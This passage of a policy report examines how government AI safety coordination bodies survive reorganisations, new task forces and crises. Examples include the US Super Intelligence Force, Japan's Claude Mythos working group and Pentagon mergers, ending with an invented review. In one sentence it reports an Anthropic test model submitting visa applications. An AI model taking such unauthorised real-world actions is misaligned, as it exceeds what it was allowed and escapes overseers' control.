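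Critics of the American centre in 2026 were mostly concerned about its independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House connection was informal. Critics worried that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a body can gain influence while losing credibility.

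Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Having three bosses in two organisations could easily cause such problems.

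A secretariat rarely chooses its body's new name or minister, but it can usually influence the document that describes the new mission, because somebody has to draft it and the secretariat knows the work. Before an election, it could list the four or five functions that matter most to member departments, such as testing models before release, sending the results to members and publishing a summary. It can then offer the new government whatever title and introduction the government wants, provided those functions stay in the text.

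A body has adapted too far when it loses its functions, which a secretariat can check a year after a change by going through its list of them. By this measure, the American centre still runs tests but no longer publishes the results. It is unclear whether other departments still receive them, which matters more for coordination. A charter could protect both publication and sharing between departments by requiring a summary within, say, 60 days of each test, unless the minister gives members a written reason for withholding it.

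### The Super Intelligence Force

A body can also lose its place when the government sets up a new one on the same subject, and may get very little warning. In September 2026 President Trump planned an "AI Force" and a new "AI czar". Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting*, that the plans had not moved forward after more than a week and that it wasn't clear they were a priority. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been a frontrunner for the czar's job, but Trump said he didn't want it.

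Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, after its first official meeting. Older bodies therefore had 11 days to ask for a role in the charter.

Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton's three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also listed Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members.

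Each vice-chair leads a committee, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's covers reporting and response, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will produce the risk report. Clayton said that David Sacks, the previous AI czar, would lead a risk study, which is probably the same project. The Labor Department will receive findings on jobs.

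This division gives every leader their own task, which is a good start, but it also gives important tasks to sceptics. Curi described Sacks and Michael as wary of anything that might slow down model development, while Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had quietly encouraged some oversight. Michael is now responsible for designing how AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He might design a system too light to be useful. But companies might be more willing to use a system from someone they don't suspect of wanting to regulate them.

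Almost immediately, the force had to respond to an incident. An Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the force has no enforcement powers of its own, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Participants in the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The force's reported charter does include studying whether companies should be legally required to report incidents.

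#### What it did to older bodies

So far the force sits above the existing bodies and gives them work. The science advisers are writing its risk report, and the Commerce Department still manages the model reviews. The testing centre's senior officials are to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, neither of whom is among the force's four leaders. Several bodies are still responsible for parts of the administration's AI work, although Curi described the force as bringing that work together.

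Its subjects also overlap with those of the TRAINS Taskforce, which the previous administration created in 2024 to test AI for national security risks. Both groups cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and biological threats. It is unclear whether the force has taken over the taskforce's work, ignored it or inherited its members. Adding both groups, along with the Chief AI Officers Council and a new Justice Department task force, to GAO's list of ten federal AI groups brings the total to 14, though some may be dormant.

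The Justice Department handled the overlap more carefully. Its memorandum of 13 October, which it made public on 5 November, says the new task force will incorporate the work of the AI task force the attorney general announced in January, so anyone who dealt with the January group can tell where its work went. The memorandum also makes the new task force the department's main contact point for the Super Intelligence Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memorandum is weaker on internal cooperation, because it says the department's offices should notify the task force of AI investigations "from time to time", and only when the task force asks.

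The force was still active on 3 December, when its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

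The White House established the force for only 120 days. Counted from the first meeting, the term ends on 12 February, 12 days after the last of those deadlines. If a company misses one, the force will have very little time to respond. Cairncross's office will presumably still exist, so pairing him with Clayton means someone could take responsibility for the accord after February. Kupor has suggested that the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. That would increase the need for a standing coordination body just as the force closes.

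Democrats have made similar criticisms of the force. According to Hindustan Times, Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Trahan's point is hard to dispute for a body set up for 120 days. Gottheimer's question can be partly answered in February, when it will be clear how many of the companies met the deadlines.

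### New councils in Canada and Japan

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026. Its 13 members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the head of the national pension fund's investment board and a former national security adviser, according to BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026). They are to advise on Canada's AI strategy, which the government published in June.

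The council followed an earlier AI task force that advised on writing the strategy. Two of the council's 13 members, Ajay Agrawal and Patrick Pichette, served on the task force, which provides some continuity. Like the American advisory committee, the council gives outside advice and can't commit departments to anything. Pichette also runs the government's new Digital Transformation Agency, which gives the council one direct route into the administration. Officials would still need their own forum to decide what to do with the council's advice.

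Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) reports that on 7 July 2026 the Japanese government decided to set up a council to overhaul the laws on developing and using AI. The government will form it by reorganising the council on digital administrative and fiscal reform, which dates from Fumio Kishida's time as prime minister. The older council itself adopted the policy guidelines containing this plan. Kishida had left office by then, so his council has survived by taking up the subject that interests his successors.

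The new council operates alongside the statutory AI Strategy Headquarters. The AI Basic Plan, which the government revised a week later, also encourages ministries to review their own rules. A ministry with an outdated rule on, say, medical software could therefore hear from two bodies at the top of government, or from neither if each assumes the other is dealing with the rule.

| New body | Effect on older bodies |
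|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | Sits above them and gives them work |
| US Justice Department task force | Absorbs the work of the department's January task force |
| Canada's national council | Follows a task force that advised on the strategy, and keeps two of its members |
| Japan's AI reform council | Replaces a digital reform council, and sits beside the AI Strategy Headquarters |

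#### What the older body can do

A new body competes mainly for officials' time. In the model year described earlier, each member department spent 112 hours on the coordination body, or about 37 hours every 120 days. If a temporary task force holds a weekly meeting that takes three hours with preparation, each department spends another 51 hours over 17 weeks. That more than doubles the total, and most departments will cut the time they give the older body because the newer one has the head of government's attention.

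The secretariat is better off making the cuts itself. It could suspend half its working meetings until the task force reports, and keep the principals' meetings, the incident contacts and any statutory duty. It could also offer the task force papers, test results and a list of who does what. A body with a 120-day deadline has no time to compile these, and its leaders will probably be grateful. They might also try to take the secretariat's staff, so the offer should cover specific pieces of work, not loans of people.

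It helps to agree on the division of work in writing while the new body is still drafting its charter. One page is enough if it covers which body leads on each shared subject, who passes information between them, and who takes over unfinished actions when the temporary body closes. The secretariat should have a draft ready, since 11 days leaves little time for twelve departments to agree on one.

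If the new body has the same members, a stronger mandate and no end date, the old one should merge with it rather than waste time defending itself. The secretariat should then try to move its staff, files and open actions together, because the new body will find it hard to use the files without people who can explain them.

### Japan's response to Claude Mythos

A crisis can bring senior people together faster than a charter can. In April 2026 Japanese officials were worried about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that could reportedly find weaknesses in computer systems quickly. On 24 April the financial services minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the Bank of Japan and the heads of the stock exchange group and the country's three largest banks. They approved a plan for a joint working group on the risks of such models, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address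 Risks from Claude Mythos* (2026).

Katayama told reporters that a cyberattack on the financial industry could immediately cause "credit uneasiness", which helps explain why top leaders attended. In the earlier checklist example, a department that contributed did all the work and got a small share of the benefit. But if an attack on one bank can frighten the customers of all the others, each bank has a large stake in the others' defences, and joining a working group takes little effort by comparison. The subject was also narrow enough for all the participants to understand their part in it.

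The participants on 24 April all came from finance, although Katayama also wanted to work with the IT industry. The listed institutions did not include the police, the National Cybersecurity Office or the AI Safety Institute, which all deal with AI-enabled attacks or AI security. For finance alone, this was a sensible way to start, since the participants could act without asking anyone else. But hospitals and railways also have vulnerable systems. If each sector reacts by forming its own group, a crisis can lead to more coordination that bypasses the national coordination body.

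It is unclear whether the financial group's activity lasted. The April announcement only described a plan, and one meeting of senior people during an alarm is weak evidence that the group stayed active after the alarm faded. Better evidence would be a second round of meetings with equally senior people, a joint exercise among the banks, or a fault that one bank found and others then fixed.

Some government-wide arrangements existed by the summer. The Cabinet Secretariat's group on critical infrastructure, part of the revised AI Basic Plan, gives cyber defence a permanent owner, which a sector's emergency group may lack. Worry about Mythos may have contributed to the group's creation, but governments had worried about cyberattacks on infrastructure for years.

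A secretariat's main choice in a crisis is whether to compete with the new group or serve it. It could give the group a seat on the coordination body, pass its findings to other sectors and offer to keep its records. It should also ask for something permanent while ministers are still interested. If senior officials' attention halved every six weeks (an invented rate), 79 per cent would remain after two weeks and 31 per cent after ten. A secretariat that already has a draft agreement on reporting incidents can put it to ministers in the second week, while one that starts by commissioning a review may not have a text until the tenth.

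A crisis also tempts ministers to sign whatever is ready, including bad proposals. Any agreement that members sign in a hurry should therefore have a review date within a year.

### Preparing before the shock

#### The handover file

New ministers and officials need to learn quickly what the body does and what will go wrong if they ignore it. A handover file could contain:

1. One page on what member departments would have to do for themselves without the body, with two or three results from the past year.
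2. Every legal duty and expiry date in the next 18 months, including those of the charter, secondments and agreements with AI companies.
3. Promises that departments made to one another outside the charter, and who made them.
4. Open disputes, with each side's position in a few lines.
5. The decisions a new minister has to make in the first three months, and what happens by default if nobody makes them.
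6. The contact in each department, and what that department most wants from the body.

The third and fourth items are the hardest to write and the most useful, because a successor can't find them in the minutes. Some departments will object to having their private bargains written down, so the secretariat may have to keep that part to itself and pass it on in conversation. In some countries, convention also prevents new ministers from seeing their predecessors' papers, so the version for ministers has to rely on facts and duties and leave out officials' advice to the previous government.

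Officials should write the file well before an election campaign and update it twice a year. If they start during the campaign, it will look like an attempt to save the body from one of the parties. The easiest way to test the file is to ask a colleague who has never worked with the body to prepare the next meeting from it, and to note where they have to phone someone because the file is missing something.

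The first page should avoid the slogans of both the outgoing government and its likely successor. "The body found a fault in software that nine hospitals use" will make sense to any minister, and work described that way is harder to cancel than work described as leadership in responsible AI.

#### Support in more than one party

In the American agency data, a president from another party raised an agency's risk of termination by about two-thirds, so support from only one party is weak protection. The testing centre began under a Democratic president but has at least one Republican defender, Representative Jay Obernolte of California. He tried with others in 2024 to establish and fund it through a spending bill, and in February 2025 he promised to reintroduce legislation. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced his bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal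 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

His help may prove decisive, but it has been slow. Sixteen months passed between the promise and the committee's decision, and the centre lost one director before the committee acted and another soon after. Legislators can protect a body's existence over several years, but they are less able to keep its posts filled or its reports coming out in the meantime.

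Civil servants in many countries can't lobby, and a secretariat that seems to be recruiting politicians to its cause will lose the trust of its own ministers. The secretariat can still report to a legislative committee with members from several parties, offer every party the same factual briefing, and invite the committee's staff to watch a joint exercise. Opposition legislators who have seen the body find a real fault have a reason to keep it if they win power.

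#### Members who will defend the body

Outside supporters can also help. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. But support from a company the centre tests is awkward, because critics already worry that the centre might soften its findings for the industry. Government departments are better defenders, particularly those the new government cares about. A government that wants growth will listen to its economy ministry, and one worried about foreign threats will listen to its security agencies, so a body needs both an economic and a security department among its satisfied members.

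Every member would prefer to leave the task of defending the body to another. The secretariat can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which department will brief a new minister on which result. Once a year, it could also ask each department to write one sentence on what it would have to do alone if the body closed, and roughly what that would cost. Some will leave the answer blank. The secretariat can then find out what those departments need before the next election and add at least one of those needs to the year's list of actions.

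## Reviewing the body and deciding whether to renew, merge or close it

Departments may defend a coordination body because it helps them, because membership requires little of them, or because it gives them a reason to see a minister. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the body does useful work, which is one reason the model charter provides for an outside review in the third year.

### Activity, output and effect

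Activity is what a body does, such as holding meetings and exercises. Output is what it produces, such as joint guidance or a shared form for reporting failures. Effect is a change in what a department does that would not have happened without the body.

A body can meet often and publish a lot without having any effect. CDO Magazine describes a website where US agencies are supposed to share lessons from buying AI. GAO reviewed four agencies and found that they still risked repeating mistakes, so it recommended that their policies require staff to collect the lessons. The website can't improve a contract until officials add lessons and buyers read them.

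Auditors, too, often have to settle for measuring outputs. By August 2026, GAO had closed six of the seven recommendations it made on the Pentagon's AI work in March 2022. It closed most of them because the department had issued a document, such as a common list of AI terms or a process for reviewing its strategy every year. It closed another, which called for a plan to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI, after the department dropped the platform and adopted alternatives. That was reasonable, but the number of closed recommendations is weak evidence of whether the military services work together better.

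Reviewers will find it hard to show the body's effect because they can't observe what departments would have done without it. Six of the ten Pentagon project officials in GAO's survey said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ. The Pentagon's Responsible AI guidance may have prompted them to look for risks, but weapons developers would probably check for some anyway.

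Statistics seldom show whether a coordination body works, because serious failures are rare. Suppose a government averages ten a year and a good body cuts that to eight. Yearly counts typically vary by about three in either direction by chance (√10 ≈ 3.2). If failures are independent, an analyst would need about 17 years of records from before the body was founded and 17 from after to have even a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. A body that makes reporting easier may also increase the number of failures recorded.

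Tracing individual changes is more practical. The reviewer can ask the department that changed a rule, not the secretariat, for a dated document that shows why. If the department had drafted the new rule before the body issued its guidance, the guidance probably didn't cause the change. If a department without a seat on the body made the same change at the same time, that is also evidence against an effect.

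### GAO's eight practices as questions

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) sets out eight practices for collaboration between agencies, with general questions about each. The table adapts these questions to an AI safety coordination body.

| GAO's practice | Question for an AI body | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | Do members name the same two or three results they want? | Separate written answers from each department |
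| Ensure accountability | Does anyone's job appraisal cover the body's work? | Appraisal criteria, and what happened after missed deadlines |
| Bridge organisational cultures | Do members mean the same thing by "AI incident"? | Ten invented cases that each department classifies alone |
| Identify and sustain leadership | Who would chair next month if the chair left today? | A named deputy, and the length of past vacancies |
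| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Who leads if a hospital's AI tool leaks data? | The answers of every department involved |
| Include relevant participants | Which department with legal duties on AI is missing? | A map of legal duties, compared with attendance lists |
| Leverage resources and information | Can members get each other's test results in time to use them? | The time a real request takes |
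| Develop and update written agreements | Do the agreements match the current organisation? | Revision dates, and names of abolished offices still in the text |

Members should answer separately, because in a meeting they will tend to agree with whoever speaks first. Otherwise, differences in how they use terms can go unnoticed for years. The US Energy Department's nuclear clean-up office coordinates research across 16 sites, and GAO found in 2021 that the sites interpreted "research and development" differently. If a health ministry reports every scan that an AI tool misreads and a finance ministry reports only large losses, the combined number of incidents is meaningless.

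GAO's examples also suggest that performance standards can be good evidence. When the US Agriculture Department was preparing to take over an animal disease laboratory from Homeland Security, it wrote the transfer into the standards of the leaders and staff involved. Officials on an AI committee probably seldom have their committee work included in their appraisals, so their managers have little reason to give them time for it.

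The State Department planned a new bureau for cybersecurity and emerging technologies without involving other agencies. Officials from six agencies that worked with it on these issues told GAO they didn't know about the plan. A reviewer who interviewed only the State Department might have missed this.

GAO arrived at the practices by reviewing research, interviewing nine specialists and six award-winning senior officials, and analysing 58 of its own reports. It chose reports that discussed collaboration or had applied earlier versions of the practices, so they can illustrate the practices but aren't evidence that groups which follow them achieve more. A body that does well on all eight questions is well organised, but it may still have no effect.

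The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025) reported that GAO had asked Congress to require interagency groups working on high-risk problems to write collaboration plans based on these practices. A later reviewer could at least check whether a group had followed its plan.

### Who should review it

An audit office is experienced at working through files, is not a member of the coordination body, and can publish what happened to its recommendations. Its presence can also speed up the work under review. When the DoD Inspector General (2024), the US Defense Department's internal watchdog, evaluated the Pentagon's AI office, it noted that the office had increased its efforts on overdue policies after the evaluation began.

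Audits are slow, though. That one took about 17 months, and the report came out five months later. Advice can also come too late to matter. In 2020, GAO recommended that the US health secretary set a time frame for a national plan to distribute COVID-19 vaccines, but it closed the recommendation in April 2022 because vaccines were already widely available.

A legislature can order a review and then change the law or the budget. GAO's review of the Pentagon's Responsible AI work stemmed from a provision in a Senate report on the 2025 defence bill, according to ExecutiveGov. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) suggested that Congress could ask GAO to compare reporting structures, or impose one itself. Congress had already required the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military,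 to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. But legislators lose interest over time, and an opposition party may care more about embarrassing the minister than about improving the committee.

Outside experts can judge the quality of a testing guide, which auditors and legislators may struggle to do. However, many of the best-informed experts are former insiders. After the Pentagon moved its AI office down a level in August 2025, the retired general Jack Shanahan said the message was that AI "isn't a priority". He had been the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the organisations that became that office, so he knew its work well but may also have been attached to the office's former standing. Experts without access to files also have to wait for results. Those who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine about the Pentagon's January 2026 reforms said they would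 watch how the department carried them out.

Members know best which papers they use, and they can review themselves at little expense. GAO once offered a self-assessment checklist drawn from more than 300 of its reports, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Key Features of Cross-Agency Collaborative Mechanisms*. But few officials will describe their own work as useless. Andrew Mapes, the AI office's acting principal deputy chief, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move criticised by Shanahan had made AI "more prominent" and let the office work faster. His explanation, that it no longer had to run its own business office, is plausible, but he did not compare delivery times before and after the move.

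A sensible compromise is for members to answer the eight questions in writing every year and for an outside reviewer to check a sample of their answers every third year. If the audit office is too busy, a retired auditor and a technical specialist could do the check in a few weeks.

### The case for merging or closing

Committees can slow decisions, because an official who could settle a question alone may wait for the next meeting so that others share the blame. They can also duplicate each other's work and let departments look busy. GAO accepts that groups may need to "cease operating" if they can't agree on an outcome or have already achieved theirs.

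New groups can multiply because adding one is often the easiest response to a problem. In 2022 GAO recommended that US agencies working on global food security set up something like a shared database, so each could see what the others planned to spend. The lead agency said it didn't plan to build a database for budget information but would explore creating a new interagency working group.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for closure in a memo of 9 January 2026, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), issued by the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now also called. "Councils proliferate while accountability diffuses," he wrote. The memo abolished the Defense Innovation Steering Group, the Defense Innovation Working Group and the CTO Council, three bodies that Breaking Defense described as overlapping, and replaced them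 with a single Action Group under the chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Michael (2026) told Congress in May that the department was leaving behind "a fragmented and siloed innovation ecosystem".

According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Memo Creates Unified Tech Enterprise for Acquisition Modernization*, Hegseth blamed an "alphabet soup of councils" for delaying progress. The memo gives no example of a decision that the three groups had delayed, so readers can't tell how much time abolishing them will save. The structure that replaces them usefully has one decision-maker, meetings that concentrate on exceptions, and documented follow-up on shortfalls. This probably suits choices about which technology to buy, but it suits a dispute between a health ministry and a data protection authority less well, because neither reports to the other.

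The memo also orders yearly reviews so that each of six organisations, including the AI office, "earns its place". The first was due by early July 2026. Michael both oversees the organisations and runs the reviews. The test is their impact on "warfighting advantage". A coordination body whose main result was the department's decision not to field a weapon could do badly on that test, even if the decision was right.

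### How the Pentagon merged its AI forums

The Pentagon had already tried a larger merger in February 2022, when it combined four organisations into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO): the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service and the team behind a data platform called Advana. The new office inherited more than 20 working groups and forums from them and put the governing ones under a single CDAO Council. Deputy chief Margaret Palmieri told FedScoop that people in government "tend to love to just add new things" and that her office wanted to simplify. The council was meant to hear from every stakeholder before an issue reached the Deputy Secretary.

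One council has much less meeting time than 20 forums. If each forum had met for two hours a month, they would have had 40 hours in total. A single two-hour council meeting leaves six minutes for each forum's subject, so the detailed work has to be done outside it. By spring 2024 the office was running a working group on its AI strategy, which was to report to the council once a year. People from 44 parts of the department attended its meetings in March and May.

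The DoD Inspector General found that much of the paperwork had not been updated to reflect the merger. A directive setting out the new office's role was due by June 2022 but was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policies. More than 60 official documents still named the four old organisations as their owners, and the drafts would have cancelled or absorbed only six of those documents. The AI office and the Chief Information Officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

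The AI office objected to part of this, saying that the lack of a formally approved implementation plan had not stopped it from overseeing the strategy because it was following guidance it had already sent to members. It blamed the department's silos for uneven use of AI, but the Inspector General replied that it had no evidence for that explanation.

The office finally issued its charter in November 2024. Nine months later the department moved the office, so the charter needed updating. A second document, setting out which parts of the department do what when they collaborate on AI, was still unfinished in August 2026. At that point, officials expected to finish it by April 2027. GAO had recommended this kind of guidance in March 2022.

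It is unclear whether the merger improved decisions. Neither the Inspector General nor GAO compared the council's decisions with those of the old forums. The Inspector General examined strategy and policy, and most of the problems it found came from combining four offices, not their committees. Some of these problems may have existed before the merger. The history on the CDAO website records the council's creation and later products, strategies and reorganisations, but no result from the council. Hegseth's memo didn't list the council among the groups it closed, but this doesn't show that the council was still meeting.

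Anyone planning a merger can avoid some of this by listing every rule, agreement and unfinished action that names the old bodies, and agreeing on a new owner for each before the merger takes effect. The Pentagon's list would have had more than 60 entries. Two or three officials could have worked through it in a few weeks, though agreeing on the owners would have taken longer.

### The case for patience

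A body may be worth keeping for an emergency that hasn't happened yet. GAO found in 2021 that several US agencies were supporting alternatives to the radioactive materials used in medicine and industry, but had no shared goals or measures. It warned that poor coordination left the government exposed to the huge costs of a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. Reviewers couldn't judge that work by counting the attacks it prevented.

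Having had no emergencies to handle is also weak evidence against a body that deals with rare events. If a serious AI emergency has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 77 per cent chance of none in five years (0.95⁵), so a well-prepared body and a useless one would both probably have none to handle in that time.

Governments can create a forum quickly, which weakens the case for keeping one in reserve. The US Super Intelligence Force had a charter 11 days after President Trump announced it. A standing body therefore has to offer things that take longer to put together, such as a signed agreement on sharing secret test results, a list of who can order a system offline, and contacts who already know one another.

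An idle committee can be defended as insurance against an emergency, so the reviewer should test whether it would work in one. Calling every emergency contact without warning takes an afternoon. If ten of twelve answer and know what they would have to do, there is something worth keeping, but if only four answer, the committee isn't providing the protection the government is paying for.

### An invented review

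An AI safety coordination body with twelve member departments has reached its third year. Nine of those departments also belong to a separate council on digital government, which handles rules for buying software. The reviewer takes four of the AI body's outputs and asks every department what it changed because of them.

| Output | Departments that say they use it | Departments with a dated document showing a change | Of these, would probably have changed anyway |
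|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist for buying AI | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Guide to testing chatbots | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Common incident form | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Statement of principles | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **37** | **14** | **5** |

Departments claim 37 uses of the body's work, but the reviewer can credit it with only nine changes. Five of them come from the incident form, which a department can't create alone because its value comes from everyone using the same one. The statement of principles has the most users but no visible effect. The contact list works, since ten of twelve departments answered an unannounced call.

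The reviewer then compares the yearly cost of each option, using $500 for a staff-day and 220 working days a year. Closing the body costs almost nothing. Renewing it unchanged takes 168 days of members' time and four secretariat staff, a total of 1,048 staff-days or $524,000. Merging it into the digital council, with a small permanent group for incidents, takes 60 days of members' time and two staff, a total of 500 staff-days or $250,000.

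With a 5 per cent yearly chance of an emergency, the merged version pays for itself if it reduces the damage from each emergency by $5 million, even if its other work is worth nothing. That seems plausible for a failure that affects hospitals or payments across the country. Full renewal would cost another $274,000 a year, mostly to produce more documents like the ones that changed little. The reviewer recommends merging, with seats on the incident group for the three departments outside the digital council, and keeping the old charter in force until every agreement and open action has a new owner.

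Several facts would change that decision:

- If the digital council already has 20 items on each two-hour agenda, AI would get about six minutes. The body should then stay separate but drop everything except incidents and testing.
- If the security agency refuses to share reports with a group under the digital ministry, the incident work needs a different host, probably at the centre of government.
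- If a new law had required the five departments to adopt the incident form, the body's credited changes would fall from nine to four. The reviewer would then look much harder at closing it.
- If only four contacts had answered, the members should get 90 days to repair the list. If a second call went no better, the government should close the body and tell each department to make its own arrangements.
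- If the yearly chance of an emergency were 1 per cent instead of 5, the merged version would have to save $25 million each time, which is a much harder case to make.

The chance of an emergency affects the result more than any figure in the table, and it is the number the reviewer knows least about. The reviewer should publish it as a guess, so that a department with better information can challenge it.
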